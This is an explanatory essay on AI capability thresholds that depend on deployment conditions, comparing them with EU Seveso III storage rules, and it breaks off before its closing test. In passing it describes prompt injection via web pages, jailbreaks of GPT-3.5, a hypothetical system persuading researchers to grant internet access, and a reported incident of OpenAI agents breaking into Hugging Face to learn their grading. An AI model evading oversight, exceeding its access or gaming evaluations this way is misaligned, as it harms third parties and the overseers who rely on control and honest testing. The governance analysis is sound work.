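# AI capability thresholds that depend on deployment conditions

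## Capabilities, deployment conditions and thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which specified precautions become mandatory. Developers of the most advanced AI systems include such thresholds in their safety policies. For example, once a model can give clear instructions for making a deadly pathogen, the developer must guard it more tightly or hold back its release. Some capabilities, however, cause serious harm only under certain deployment conditions. These conditions are everything outside the model that shapes what it can do in use: its users, its tools and permissions, the setting and scale of use, the supervision and the safeguards. A system crosses a conditional threshold only when it has a particular capability and the stated deployment conditions are also present.

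A model that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks may be deployed in a chat window, where a user types a question and gets text back. If the text contains a working attack, a person still has to run it against a target they can reach.

A model run as an agent uses tools and carries out many steps with little oversight. An agent connected to the internet can probe live servers directly. It also reads web pages written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to hijack it. In a working draft on AI and security policy, ekr (2026) describes the current best practice for systems exposed to outside input as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

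Finally, if a power company gives the agent administrator rights on the network that runs its substations, a mistake or an instruction altered by an attacker can cut off a city's electricity. The agent does not need its hacking skill to do this, because its rights already allow the commands.

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the same in all three settings, so inspecting them would not show which setting the model is in. Yet the worst plausible outcome ranges from a bad paragraph to a blackout. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the social impact of a given level of capability also depends on where and how people deploy and use the system, and on how others respond.

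### The terms

Capability means what an AI system can do when someone prompts it well and supplies adequate resources. This definition is deliberately broad, so a model that produces a working attack only after an expert has spent a week on the prompts still has the capability, even if casual users never see it. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues instead defines capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions", which includes the conditions in the capability itself. A conditional threshold has to treat capability and conditions separately, because otherwise it counts the conditions twice.

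A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an Apollo Research paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The model usually declined when users asked for harmful content, but users who "jailbroke" it by finding prompts that got round the refusals showed that it could produce such content. Propensities are also harder to test than capabilities. One success in any setting proves that a capability exists, but a claim about what a system tends to do needs evidence from a representative sample of an enormous range of settings.

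An affordance is a resource or opportunity for acting on the world that people give to a system, such as internet access or a program for running code. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. In an example from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), an agent might be able to read posts on a social media site but not publish any. For the power company, the network connection is the affordance and the administrator rights are the permission. If the agent had read-only rights over the same connection, it could chart the load on every line but couldn't change anything.

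Safeguards are measures that make harmful use or behaviour less likely. They include input and output filters, monitoring, access checks, and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. It makes more sense to count refusal training as a deployment condition, even though its results are stored in the weights. It changes the model's propensities but leaves most of the underlying capability in place, and anyone who holds the weights can try to train it away.

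Who holds the weights affects every other deployment condition. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and gives users access through its own servers, so it can add a filter, remove a tool or close an account. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and each person who does sets the conditions for their own copy.

European regulation already uses a similar division. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign, groups possible sources of risk into capabilities, propensities, and "affordances and other systemic risk sources". The last group covers access to tools and critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the release strategy. Most of its contents would count as deployment conditions.

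### From training to effects

Sharkey and colleagues place these terms in a causal chain, which they trace backwards from an AI system's effects on the world. Read forwards, the chain starts with institutions (laws, norms and company structures), which shape developers' decisions about training, security and deployment. The training design determines how much computing power and what data go into training. By learning from that data, the network comes to implement algorithms, and this internal structure gives the system its capabilities and propensities. Affordances then determine which capabilities the system can exercise. The system's behaviour is what it actually does, and this behaviour affects the world.

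Deployment and security decisions both affect which affordances an AI system has. Through deployment, a developer deliberately gives the system some affordances. Good security prevents it from getting others by accident, for instance after a thief copies the weights. Deployment consists of choices about who gets access, when, and to which functions, so a developer can open a system to a few trusted testers months before releasing it to the public.

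For setting thresholds, the most useful part of the framework is its division of capability into three nested sets. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities, which lie between the two, are what it could do with its present affordances plus any others it could obtain from its current situation. A chatbot whose weights are in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual capability. The paper's example of a reachable capability is GPT-4 adding two six-digit numbers, which it might fail to do unaided but could do by using a web browser to find a calculator.

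Capability as defined above is absolute capability. It is the same in the chat window, on the open internet and inside the power company, while contextual capabilities grow from each setting to the next. Reachable capabilities are harder to determine. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal where researchers type to it. If it is capable enough, it may talk the researchers into giving it internet access. A condition such as "has no internet access" is therefore weaker protection against a very capable system than against a modest one, and anyone who writes such a condition should consider what the system could gain access to as well as what it already has.

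The paper treats a system's absolute capabilities and its affordances as independent, and argues that the need for auditing increases with each. Its main policy recommendation is therefore that auditors should examine any proposed change to a system's affordances, such as new tools, wider distribution or looser guardrails, even if the model itself has not changed.

The independence has limits, as the paper notes. Very capable systems attract thieves and may become able to copy themselves elsewhere, so high capability tends to bring unplanned affordances. An operator may also give a system skills that the bare model lacked by putting the manual for a piece of hacking software into its standing instructions or a database it consults. The paper counts instructions and databases as parts of the system, so by its definition such a change raises even the absolute capabilities. Systems with identical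 weights can therefore differ in capability, and a test of the bare model can understate what the finished system can do.

### Four triggers for a restriction

Rules for AI can attach to different points on this chain. The earliest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked by President Trump, set the threshold for reporting duties at 10^26. Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can verify it afterwards.

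Training compute is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less accurate with time. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. After three years at that pace, or four doublings, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. In a statement published on *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face its systemic-risk obligations, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon be unsuitable. Training compute also doesn't account for deployment, since a model has the same figure in the chat window and at the power company.

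A capability threshold is the level of performance at which precautions start. Evaluators measure performance by giving the model tasks, such as breaking into a test network. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes capability thresholds as the most common trigger in company safety policies. It also acknowledges that these thresholds alone can miss contextual factors in how people use a system after release.

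Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a risk threshold sets a limit on that combination. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches an AI equivalent: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Such a threshold accounts for deployment conditions automatically, because they change the probability. But nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably, so the paper recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, with training compute as an initial filter. It also warns that companies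 setting capability thresholds have looked mostly at whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and much less at how likely the harm is, which can make the thresholds too strict where, for example, malicious actors have no access to the model.

Deployment conditions can also be a trigger. In this case, a regulator checks which accounts can reach the model, which commands it may send, and whether a person approves them. Many of these facts are recorded in a configuration file or a contract. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, expressly allow thresholds based on "deployment contexts". Existing rules make little use of this option. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks and compute thresholds set out what developers must do as capability rises, but include little about who downstream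 may obtain the capability.

Deployment conditions alone are an imprecise trigger. A rule against AI with any access to a power network would cover both a simple program that forecasts demand and an agent that can rewrite the control software. A conditional threshold combines deployment conditions with a capability. It accounts for two of the main drivers of risk, both observable, without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of a blackout.

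### Capability thresholds with and without mitigations

The phrase "capability threshold" has two meanings, and the same system can cross the threshold under one but not the other. The Frontier Model Forum defines the threshold by the capabilities that would pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". Evaluators using this definition test the model with its safeguards off or try to bypass them, and treat safeguards as a response to a crossed threshold. Under the other meaning, evaluators test the system with its safeguards included, and it crosses the threshold only if users can reach the dangerous capability despite them. The Seoul commitments also allow this reading, since they list "implemented safeguards" among the things that can define a threshold. Older safety-critical industries distinguish inherent risk from residual risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*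 (2026) explains as the levels of risk before and after mitigations.

Suppose a hosted model can plan an attack on a power network, and a filter stops nearly every request for such a plan. If the threshold's definition doesn't count mitigations, the model has crossed the threshold and precautions are due, of which the filter may be one. If the definition does count them, the model is below the threshold and its developer needs to take no further precautions. The difference matters most if the filter fails or someone steals the weights. Under the first definition, the developer should already have protected the weights. Under the second, the model crosses the threshold only when the weights are stolen, which is too late to start protecting them. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the developer used.

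### The form of a conditional threshold

A conditional threshold applies restriction R when a model has capability C and is deployed under conditions D. C is best measured without safeguards, and D should then include them along with the tools, permissions and users. If C were measured with safeguards in place, a filter could be counted twice, once for lowering the measured capability and again for improving the conditions.

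For the power company, C might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial control software without human help. D might be that the system can send commands to a live power network without a person approving each one. R might be a ban on running the system. The model in the chat window meets C but not D, so the restriction does not apply. The agent with administrator rights and no one approving its commands meets both. The agent on the open internet is harder to classify. It has no access to the power network now, but a system that meets C might be able to break in. Whether it meets D depends on whether the drafter defined D by contextual or reachable capabilities.

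Without D, the rule is an ordinary capability threshold or, if R is an outright ban, a fixed limit, also called a red line, which applies whatever the deployment conditions. When R is a ban, "if C and D, then forbidden" is equivalent to "if C, then avoid D". For example, a company policy that requires human approval once a model reaches a certain capability rules out the same situations as a rule that forbids running such a model without human approval.

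The company policy and the conditional rule differ in who has to monitor the system and when. Under the company policy, the duty begins with a test result, which the developer usually has before release. Under the conditional rule, it can begin on any later day, when an operator unknown to the developer connects a new tool or removes the approval step and the system crosses the threshold with its weights unchanged. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* partly addresses this by requiring signatories to update their risk report on a model when a material change in its affordances or use, such as access to additional tools, seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable.

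## How storage rules for hazardous materials set their limits

Chemical safety law has used conditional thresholds for decades. In the European Union, a merchant can keep a hundred tonnes of ammonium nitrate fertiliser without coming under the rules on major accidents. A merchant who keeps 6,000 tonnes of the same fertiliser on one site must show the authorities how the company will prevent an explosion, and people living nearby must receive instructions on what to do if one happens.

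The rules are named after Seveso in northern Italy, where an accident at a chemical plant on 10 July 1976 exposed thousands of people to a cloud of dioxin, a long-lasting pollutant. The first Seveso directive came into force in 1982, according to The Brussels Times' *Seveso disaster’s legacy persists as EU vows tougher safety rules* (2026). The current version is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), or Seveso III.

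### From substance to duties

Seveso III applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole location under one operator's control. The operator starts by looking up each substance on the site in Annex I. The first part of the annex covers broad hazard categories, such as flammable gases, so it includes chemicals that the annex does not name. The second part has 48 entries for named substances or groups of them, and a named entry overrides the general category.

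Most entries have two quantities, one that makes a site a lower-tier establishment and a larger one that makes it upper-tier. The European Union sets these at 50 and 200 tonnes for liquefied flammable gases such as propane, 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes for petrol and similar fuels. Some very toxic substances have only an upper-tier quantity. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal in India in 1984, it is 0.15 tonnes.

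The limits apply to the largest quantity that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. An operator who usually holds 30 tonnes of gas but takes a delivery of 40 more every winter must count 70. The operator must also count substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, such as the dioxin that formed in a runaway reaction at Seveso. Reachable capabilities are the nearest equivalent for AI systems.

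An operator may exceed these quantities but then takes on legal duties. In both tiers, the operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to inspectors at any time. The operator must also notify the authority of the substances on site, their form and amount, and the site's surroundings, and must write a policy for preventing major accidents.

An upper-tier operator must also submit a safety report that identifies the possible accident scenarios and demonstrates that the site has the necessary measures against them. The operator writes an emergency plan for the site, and public authorities write one for the area outside. Each must test its plan at least every three years. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on a systematic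 appraisal of the hazards.

Operators must update their documents and inform the authority before making any change in quantity, form or process that could significantly affect the hazard. Planners must take account of the need for safe distances between these sites and homes, public buildings and major roads.

Authorities prohibit a site from operating only as a last resort, when its safety measures are seriously deficient. The European Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports that nine member states prohibited the operation of 67 establishments from 2019 to 2022. At the end of that period, the directive covered 11,059 establishments, about 43% of them upper-tier. Inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, and the rest were on appraisal-based schedules. In 2022, authorities had not tested 21% of the external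 emergency plans within the previous three years, which they mostly attributed to the pandemic. The accident database for the period contained 62 published major accidents. The Commission takes this low frequency as evidence that the directive works, but it does not compare these sites with similar ones outside such rules.

### One substance, several thresholds

Ammonium nitrate has four entries in Annex I because its tendency to explode depends on its concentration, its purity and what has happened to it since manufacture.

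| Form of ammonium nitrate | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Compound fertiliser, mixed with phosphate or potash, that can go on decomposing by itself | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fertiliser grade, with more nitrate | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Technical grade, with a high nitrate content and very little combustible matter | 350 | 2,500 |
| Rejected or returned "off-specs" material, and fertiliser that fails a detonation test | 10 | 50 |

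The lower-tier quantity in the last row is 500 times smaller than the one in the first. A batch of fertiliser can move from the 1,250-tonne entry to the 10-tonne entry if it degrades and the farmer sends it back for reworking. Whether the directive applies can also depend on who holds the material. When the European Union revised the nitrate entries in 2003 to include off-specs material, it stated that the directive should not apply to the farmer's site while degraded fertiliser is kept there before collection.

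The entries for flammable liquids are even more similar to the conditional thresholds in the previous section. Acetone, a common solvent, normally has a lower-tier quantity of 5,000 tonnes. If the operator processes it at a pressure or temperature that may create a major-accident hazard, the quantity falls to 50 tonnes. If the operator keeps it above its boiling point, the quantity is 10 tonnes. The acetone is chemically identical in all three cases, just as a model's weights can be identical in different deployments.

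Some liquids are not classified as flammable because they do not keep burning in a standard test under ordinary conditions. Under a note to these entries in the directive, that result does not count when the liquid is at high temperature or pressure.

### Adding up several substances

With separate thresholds alone, a site could hold 49 tonnes of liquefied gas and 349 tonnes of technical-grade ammonium nitrate and stay outside the directive, one tonne short on each. The addition rule prevents this. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its threshold, Q, and adds the fractions. The site is covered if

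q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a site holds 20 tonnes of liquefied flammable gas and 200 tonnes of technical-grade nitrate. Using the lower-tier quantities, the sum is 20/50 + 200/350, or 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97, so the site is just below the lower tier. If the operator takes in another 20 tonnes of nitrate, the sum rises to 20/50 + 220/350 = 1.03, and the site enters the lower tier. With the upper-tier quantities, the sum is only 20/200 + 220/2,500 = 0.19, so the site is well below the upper tier.

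The result depends heavily on how the material is classified. If the original 200 tonnes were fertiliser grade, the sum would be only 0.56. If they were off-specs material, they alone would be four times the upper-tier quantity.

Operators calculate the sum three times, once each for health, physical and environmental hazards. The gas burns and the nitrate supplies oxygen to a fire, so both are physical hazards and go into the same sum. A substance that is only poisonous would go into the health sum and would not bring this site's physical sum any closer to the threshold.

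The formula is an administrative convention, not a model of an accident. It gives the same answer whether the gas tank is beside the nitrate or at the far end of the site. Location matters only for small amounts. An operator may leave up to 2% of a threshold quantity (one tonne for the gas) out of the calculation if it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

### Thresholds in the United States

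The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets a single threshold quantity for each listed chemical. Its *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to a "process" that involves at least that quantity, whereas the European rule applies to the whole establishment. OSHA's *Appendix A to §1910.119* sets the threshold for anhydrous ammonia, a fertiliser and refrigerant, at 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), compared with a European lower-tier quantity of 50 tonnes. For arsine, a highly poisonous gas, OSHA's threshold is 100 pounds (45 kilograms) and the European one is 200 kilograms.

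The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a separate list of toxic and flammable substances for its Risk Management Program. The two sets of thresholds differ enough that *OSHA and EPA Lists of Highly Hazardous Substances and Threshold Quantities* (1996), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, shows them side by side to help contractors work out which rules apply.

The International Fire Code, a model text that many US states and cities adopt, limits the quantity of each class of hazardous material in each control area of a building, which is a space enclosed by fire-resistant construction. Many of these limits double if the building has sprinklers throughout, and they are lower on upper floors. An owner who wants to store more has to meet stricter building standards.

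Fire codes therefore allow higher limits when certain safeguards are in place, but Seveso III does not. Sprinklers may help a European operator satisfy an inspector, but they do not raise the 350-tonne threshold for technical-grade ammonium nitrate. AI developers similarly have to choose whether their capability thresholds should depend on the mitigations in place.

### The explosion at West, Texas

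The West Fertilizer Company sold ammonium nitrate and other supplies to farmers around West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. On 17 April 2013 its fertiliser building caught fire. About 20 minutes after the first reports of smoke, roughly 30 US tons of the ammonium nitrate detonated. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) records 15 deaths, 12 of them emergency responders, more than 260 injuries, and damage to more than 150 buildings outside the site.

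The site had opened in 1962, and for decades the nitrate had been an ordinary farm product. The company kept it in plywood bins inside a wood-framed building that also held seed and twine and had no automatic sprinklers. The board concluded that the bins, the other building materials and the lack of sprinklers plausibly contributed to the detonation. The volunteer fire department had not planned for a fire at the site, and its members probably did not know that the nitrate could detonate.

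The plant's surroundings had changed too. In 1972 the nearest group of homes and the nursing home were about 500 feet away. The town later grew towards the plant, and an intermediate school ended up a little more than 200 feet from the property line. The explosion destroyed much of the town's school property, but it happened at 7:51 p.m., outside school hours.

The company's 17 tons of ammonia were more than three times the threshold quantity on OSHA's list of highly hazardous chemicals, but the list had no entry for ammonium nitrate, the material that exploded. The Center for Public Integrity's *Deadly Texas fertilizer plant explosion blamed on regulatory failures* (2014) reported from the board's preliminary findings that Texas also had no state fire code. According to IEN's *West Report OK'd, Stricter Ammonium Nitrate Standards Urged*, the board later recommended that the EPA require risk-management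 plans from sites with large stocks of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, and that OSHA set standards for handling it as a highly hazardous chemical.

Adding the nitrate to a list might not have been enough to bring the site under regulation. At the time of the explosion, the company had at most 60 tons of it in the building and another 100 in a railcar, about 145 tonnes in all. That is 12% of the European lower-tier quantity for fertiliser grade. The ammonia, about 15 tonnes, adds another 31%, so the sum for physical hazards is roughly 0.43, below the 1 at which Seveso III would have covered the site. The 10- and 50-tonne quantities would have applied only if the fertiliser had failed the detonation test, and the site would then have been upper-tier.

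The European nitrate thresholds therefore depend on the material's composition and amount, not on plywood walls, missing sprinklers or a school next door. Regulators deal with those conditions through the duties that begin once a site crosses the threshold, or through separate fire and planning rules that apply below it. West was small enough to avoid the threshold duties and was subject to few fire or planning rules. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found 19 other Texas sites with more than 10,000 pounds of the same fertiliser within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

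### Chemical regulation as a model for AI

Earlier proposals to model AI regulation on chemical regulation drew on rules other than storage limits. Dodds's *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* offers a thought experiment based on REACH, the EU's system for registering chemicals. Under REACH, companies that make or import large amounts of a potentially hazardous substance must register it and supply safety data, on the principle of "no data no market". Companies that register the same substance share test results and costs, partly to avoid repeating experiments on animals.

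Dodds suggests that developers of certain well-defined applications, such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, could likewise register their systems, test them by agreed protocols, document their safety and share data. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers but has no equivalent of a storage quantity or tier. Dodds also acknowledges that society may prefer to ban or discourage some applications.

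Storage rules seem to have attracted less attention as an analogy for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies used for AI, from electricity to nuclear weapons, and hazardous storage is not among them. The nearest are AI as an environmental pollutant and as a "toxin" in the information landscape, and both concern harm that spreads through ordinary use. The survey also warns that an analogy can mislead policymakers if it misses a key trait of the technology.

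### What storage limits assume

Storage limits depend on five assumptions about the material, most of which fail for software that anyone can copy.

1. Inspectors can weigh it. The operator and the inspector can each measure the stock and should get the same answer, and standard tests help to settle which entry applies.
2. It stays where it is. Seveso III counts quantities per establishment and leaves most transport to other laws. Safety distances and external emergency plans only make sense for a hazard with an address.
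3. Its owner misses it when someone steals it. A thief who takes ten tonnes of nitrate leaves a pile that is ten tonnes smaller.
4. Replacing it takes effort. An operator who loses a stock needs a supplier, money and transport to build up another. When the Chemical Safety Board published its report on West, only two companies made fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate in the United States.
5. It is dangerous in bulk. A bag of fertiliser cannot flatten a school, so regulators can ignore small holdings and concentrate on large ones. This assumption weakens as substances become more potent. The upper-tier quantity for the dioxins that gave Seveso its name is one kilogram, and pathogens, which can multiply from a trace, need rules of another kind.

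## Choosing between a fixed limit and a conditional one

Anyone who drafts a limit on an AI capability must first decide whether to make it fixed or conditional on how the model is deployed. A conditional limit resembles storage law for ammonium nitrate, which lets merchants keep the chemical but regulates how they store it. Writers on AI policy disagree about what to regulate. Some want rules about use, some want limits on dangerous models wherever they run, some would stop the training of such models, and some would regulate the companies that build them.

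### Safety as a matter of use

Safety engineers traditionally judge a system in the setting where it will work. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers studying the most advanced AI models more often look at what a model could do in any setting.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that this research is mostly misdirected. They first set out their view in full in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Suppose an attacker asks a model for an email telling an employee that a deadline is close and that they must open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing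 emails only by refusing to write any emails. The same problem arises with pathogens, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern synthetic biology in general. A model that could never help such a person would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject giving the model more context, such as access to the user's personal data, to help it judge intent. They argue that this would break the security principle that software should have only the access it needs, and would give thieves a new route to the data. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, through email filters, browser warnings, and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials.

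*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) makes a similar case with vehicles, pointing out that an experienced driver taking a heavy pickup truck down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager driving a small Fiat at 90. Most countries still require a special licence for a 40-tonne lorry, however, because its mass matters whoever is driving. A law teacher commenting at AI as Normal Technology raised the same difficulty with planes and drugs, whose properties regulators examine closely even though people can also misuse them. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

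Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. For other content, the phishing example shows only that the model cannot tell a marketer from a criminal. The developer of a hosted model may be able to. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that an account may have sent hundreds of requests, and an analyst who reads them together has far more information than a model answering one.

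A harder test of the view came in 2026, when hundreds of AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. No malicious user took part, and OpenAI had not released the agents to customers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still regard the incident as mainly a security failure and believe that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it.

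The attack on Hugging Face does not rule out conditional limits, but they must also cover a company's own test environment. Like a customer's office, a test environment has tools, permissions and supervision. A limit that took effect only at release would not have applied to the agents that carried out the attack.

### Capabilities that are dangerous in themselves

Some people who worry about AI systems escaping human control think the danger depends mainly on the system itself and only secondarily on its setting. They argue that a system that would be dangerous with internet access is dangerous without it too, because somebody may later connect it, by accident or on purpose, without changing the system itself. They compare it to dynamite, which people consider dangerous even when there is no match nearby. They accept restricted access as a precaution but consider it too insecure to justify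 calling the system safe.

The OpenAI agents support this argument, and so does the history of Claude Mythos Preview. According to MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, its developer, Anthropic, said in April 2026 that the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous to release publicly. The newsletter Resilient Cyber later relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to the model through a contractor. A restriction on who could use the model had failed, while its capability had not changed.

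Governments classify dynamite as an explosive wherever it is, but they let quarries use it under rules about licences, storage and handling. Its properties make precautions necessary, but the law mostly sets conditions on its use rather than a fixed limit. For AI, the analogy supports measuring capability without safeguards, so that restricted access to a model never counts as evidence that the model is harmless. It doesn't show that a ban is always the right response to a dangerous capability.

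Dynamite also has a fixed explosive power, whereas an AI system's capability can grow after training. *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* describes how a system can improve without any change to its base model when its operator gives it more computing power for each answer or better "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. Critics of the dynamite comparison add that access can create capabilities, since a system trained through rich interaction with the real world may learn things that an isolated one would not. A finding that a model is harmless "in itself" therefore holds only for the tools and computing power that its testers tried.

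### Stopping before the dangerous system exists

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would act earlier still. They are concerned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human goals, and that a system with other goals could permanently disempower humanity, leaving no chance to try again.

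Deployment conditions look weak against a system of that kind, because it might obtain the access its operators had withheld. Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason for acting before training. Once a system exists that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control everywhere it might run as well as the training of its successors, and controls on running models are more invasive than controls on training them.

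Under one proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The coalition would track AI chips and forbid anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models, including some that exceed the limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

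The proposal also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken this compute threshold, as they would any other. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years, and nobody has to ask permission below that level. A single invention can reduce the requirement faster than this average. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold.

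In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such controls would fail and cause harm. The knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, and as costs fall, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce them. If a few companies held all the powerful models, one flaw could affect everything built on them. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers so heavily that no defence is affordable. Even where defenders can eventually win, as perhaps in computer security, AI may be able to attack critical systems before defenders finish repairing them.

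It is also hard to define what the law forbids. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses whether a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training pipeline. It is also unclear whether a ban would cover an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, would have to make such distinctions. A compute ceiling avoids this problem by measuring compute instead, but it misses improvements made after training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also admit that their plan would give up benefits and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not exist.

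How far to accept their view depends mostly on the stakes. They hold that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Kapoor and Narayanan think that such probabilities have no sound basis and that policy should not rest on them. But the argument about timing doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. If deployment conditions become less dependable as a system becomes more capable, then at some level of capability a drafter should stop relying on them, and a fixed limit has to take effect before a system reaches that level. This supports a fixed limit at the top of the capability scale, but it has little bearing on a model that might give bad medical advice.

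### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the main trigger for regulation should be a company's spending on AI development, rather than the model or its use. Duties would fall on any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare these companies to banks, which regulators supervise directly because a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve a drug as a product because its maker's later actions rarely make it more dangerous once it has left the factory.

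Critics of technical triggers argue that they go out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics, yet would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. Some dangers also don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

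They are equally critical of rules on use, citing HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs and services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users can also do little about a model that has learned during training to deceive them.

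A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law can already treat related firms as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Their answer is weaker for dangerous models from smaller developers. They concede that if such models spread widely, strict rules on using and possessing powerful models might become necessary, which would seriously restrict personal liberty. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be needed, but they call such rules incomplete because search engines, app stores and cloud services also shape how AI reaches people.

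Congress is already considering a version of the idea in the proposed FRONTIER Act. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill's strictest tier would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

A spending threshold determines which companies have duties, but not what those companies are forbidden to do. It would also miss a power company that gives an AI agent administrator rights over its substations, because the power company develops no AI. A conditional threshold can discourage testing. If the duty to test begins only when a developer finds something dangerous, the developer has an incentive not to look. The duty to test should therefore depend on the developer's size, and the restrictions should depend on what the tests find.

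### A test for choosing

These arguments point to four questions about a hazard. A conditional limit suits it when the answer to all four is yes.

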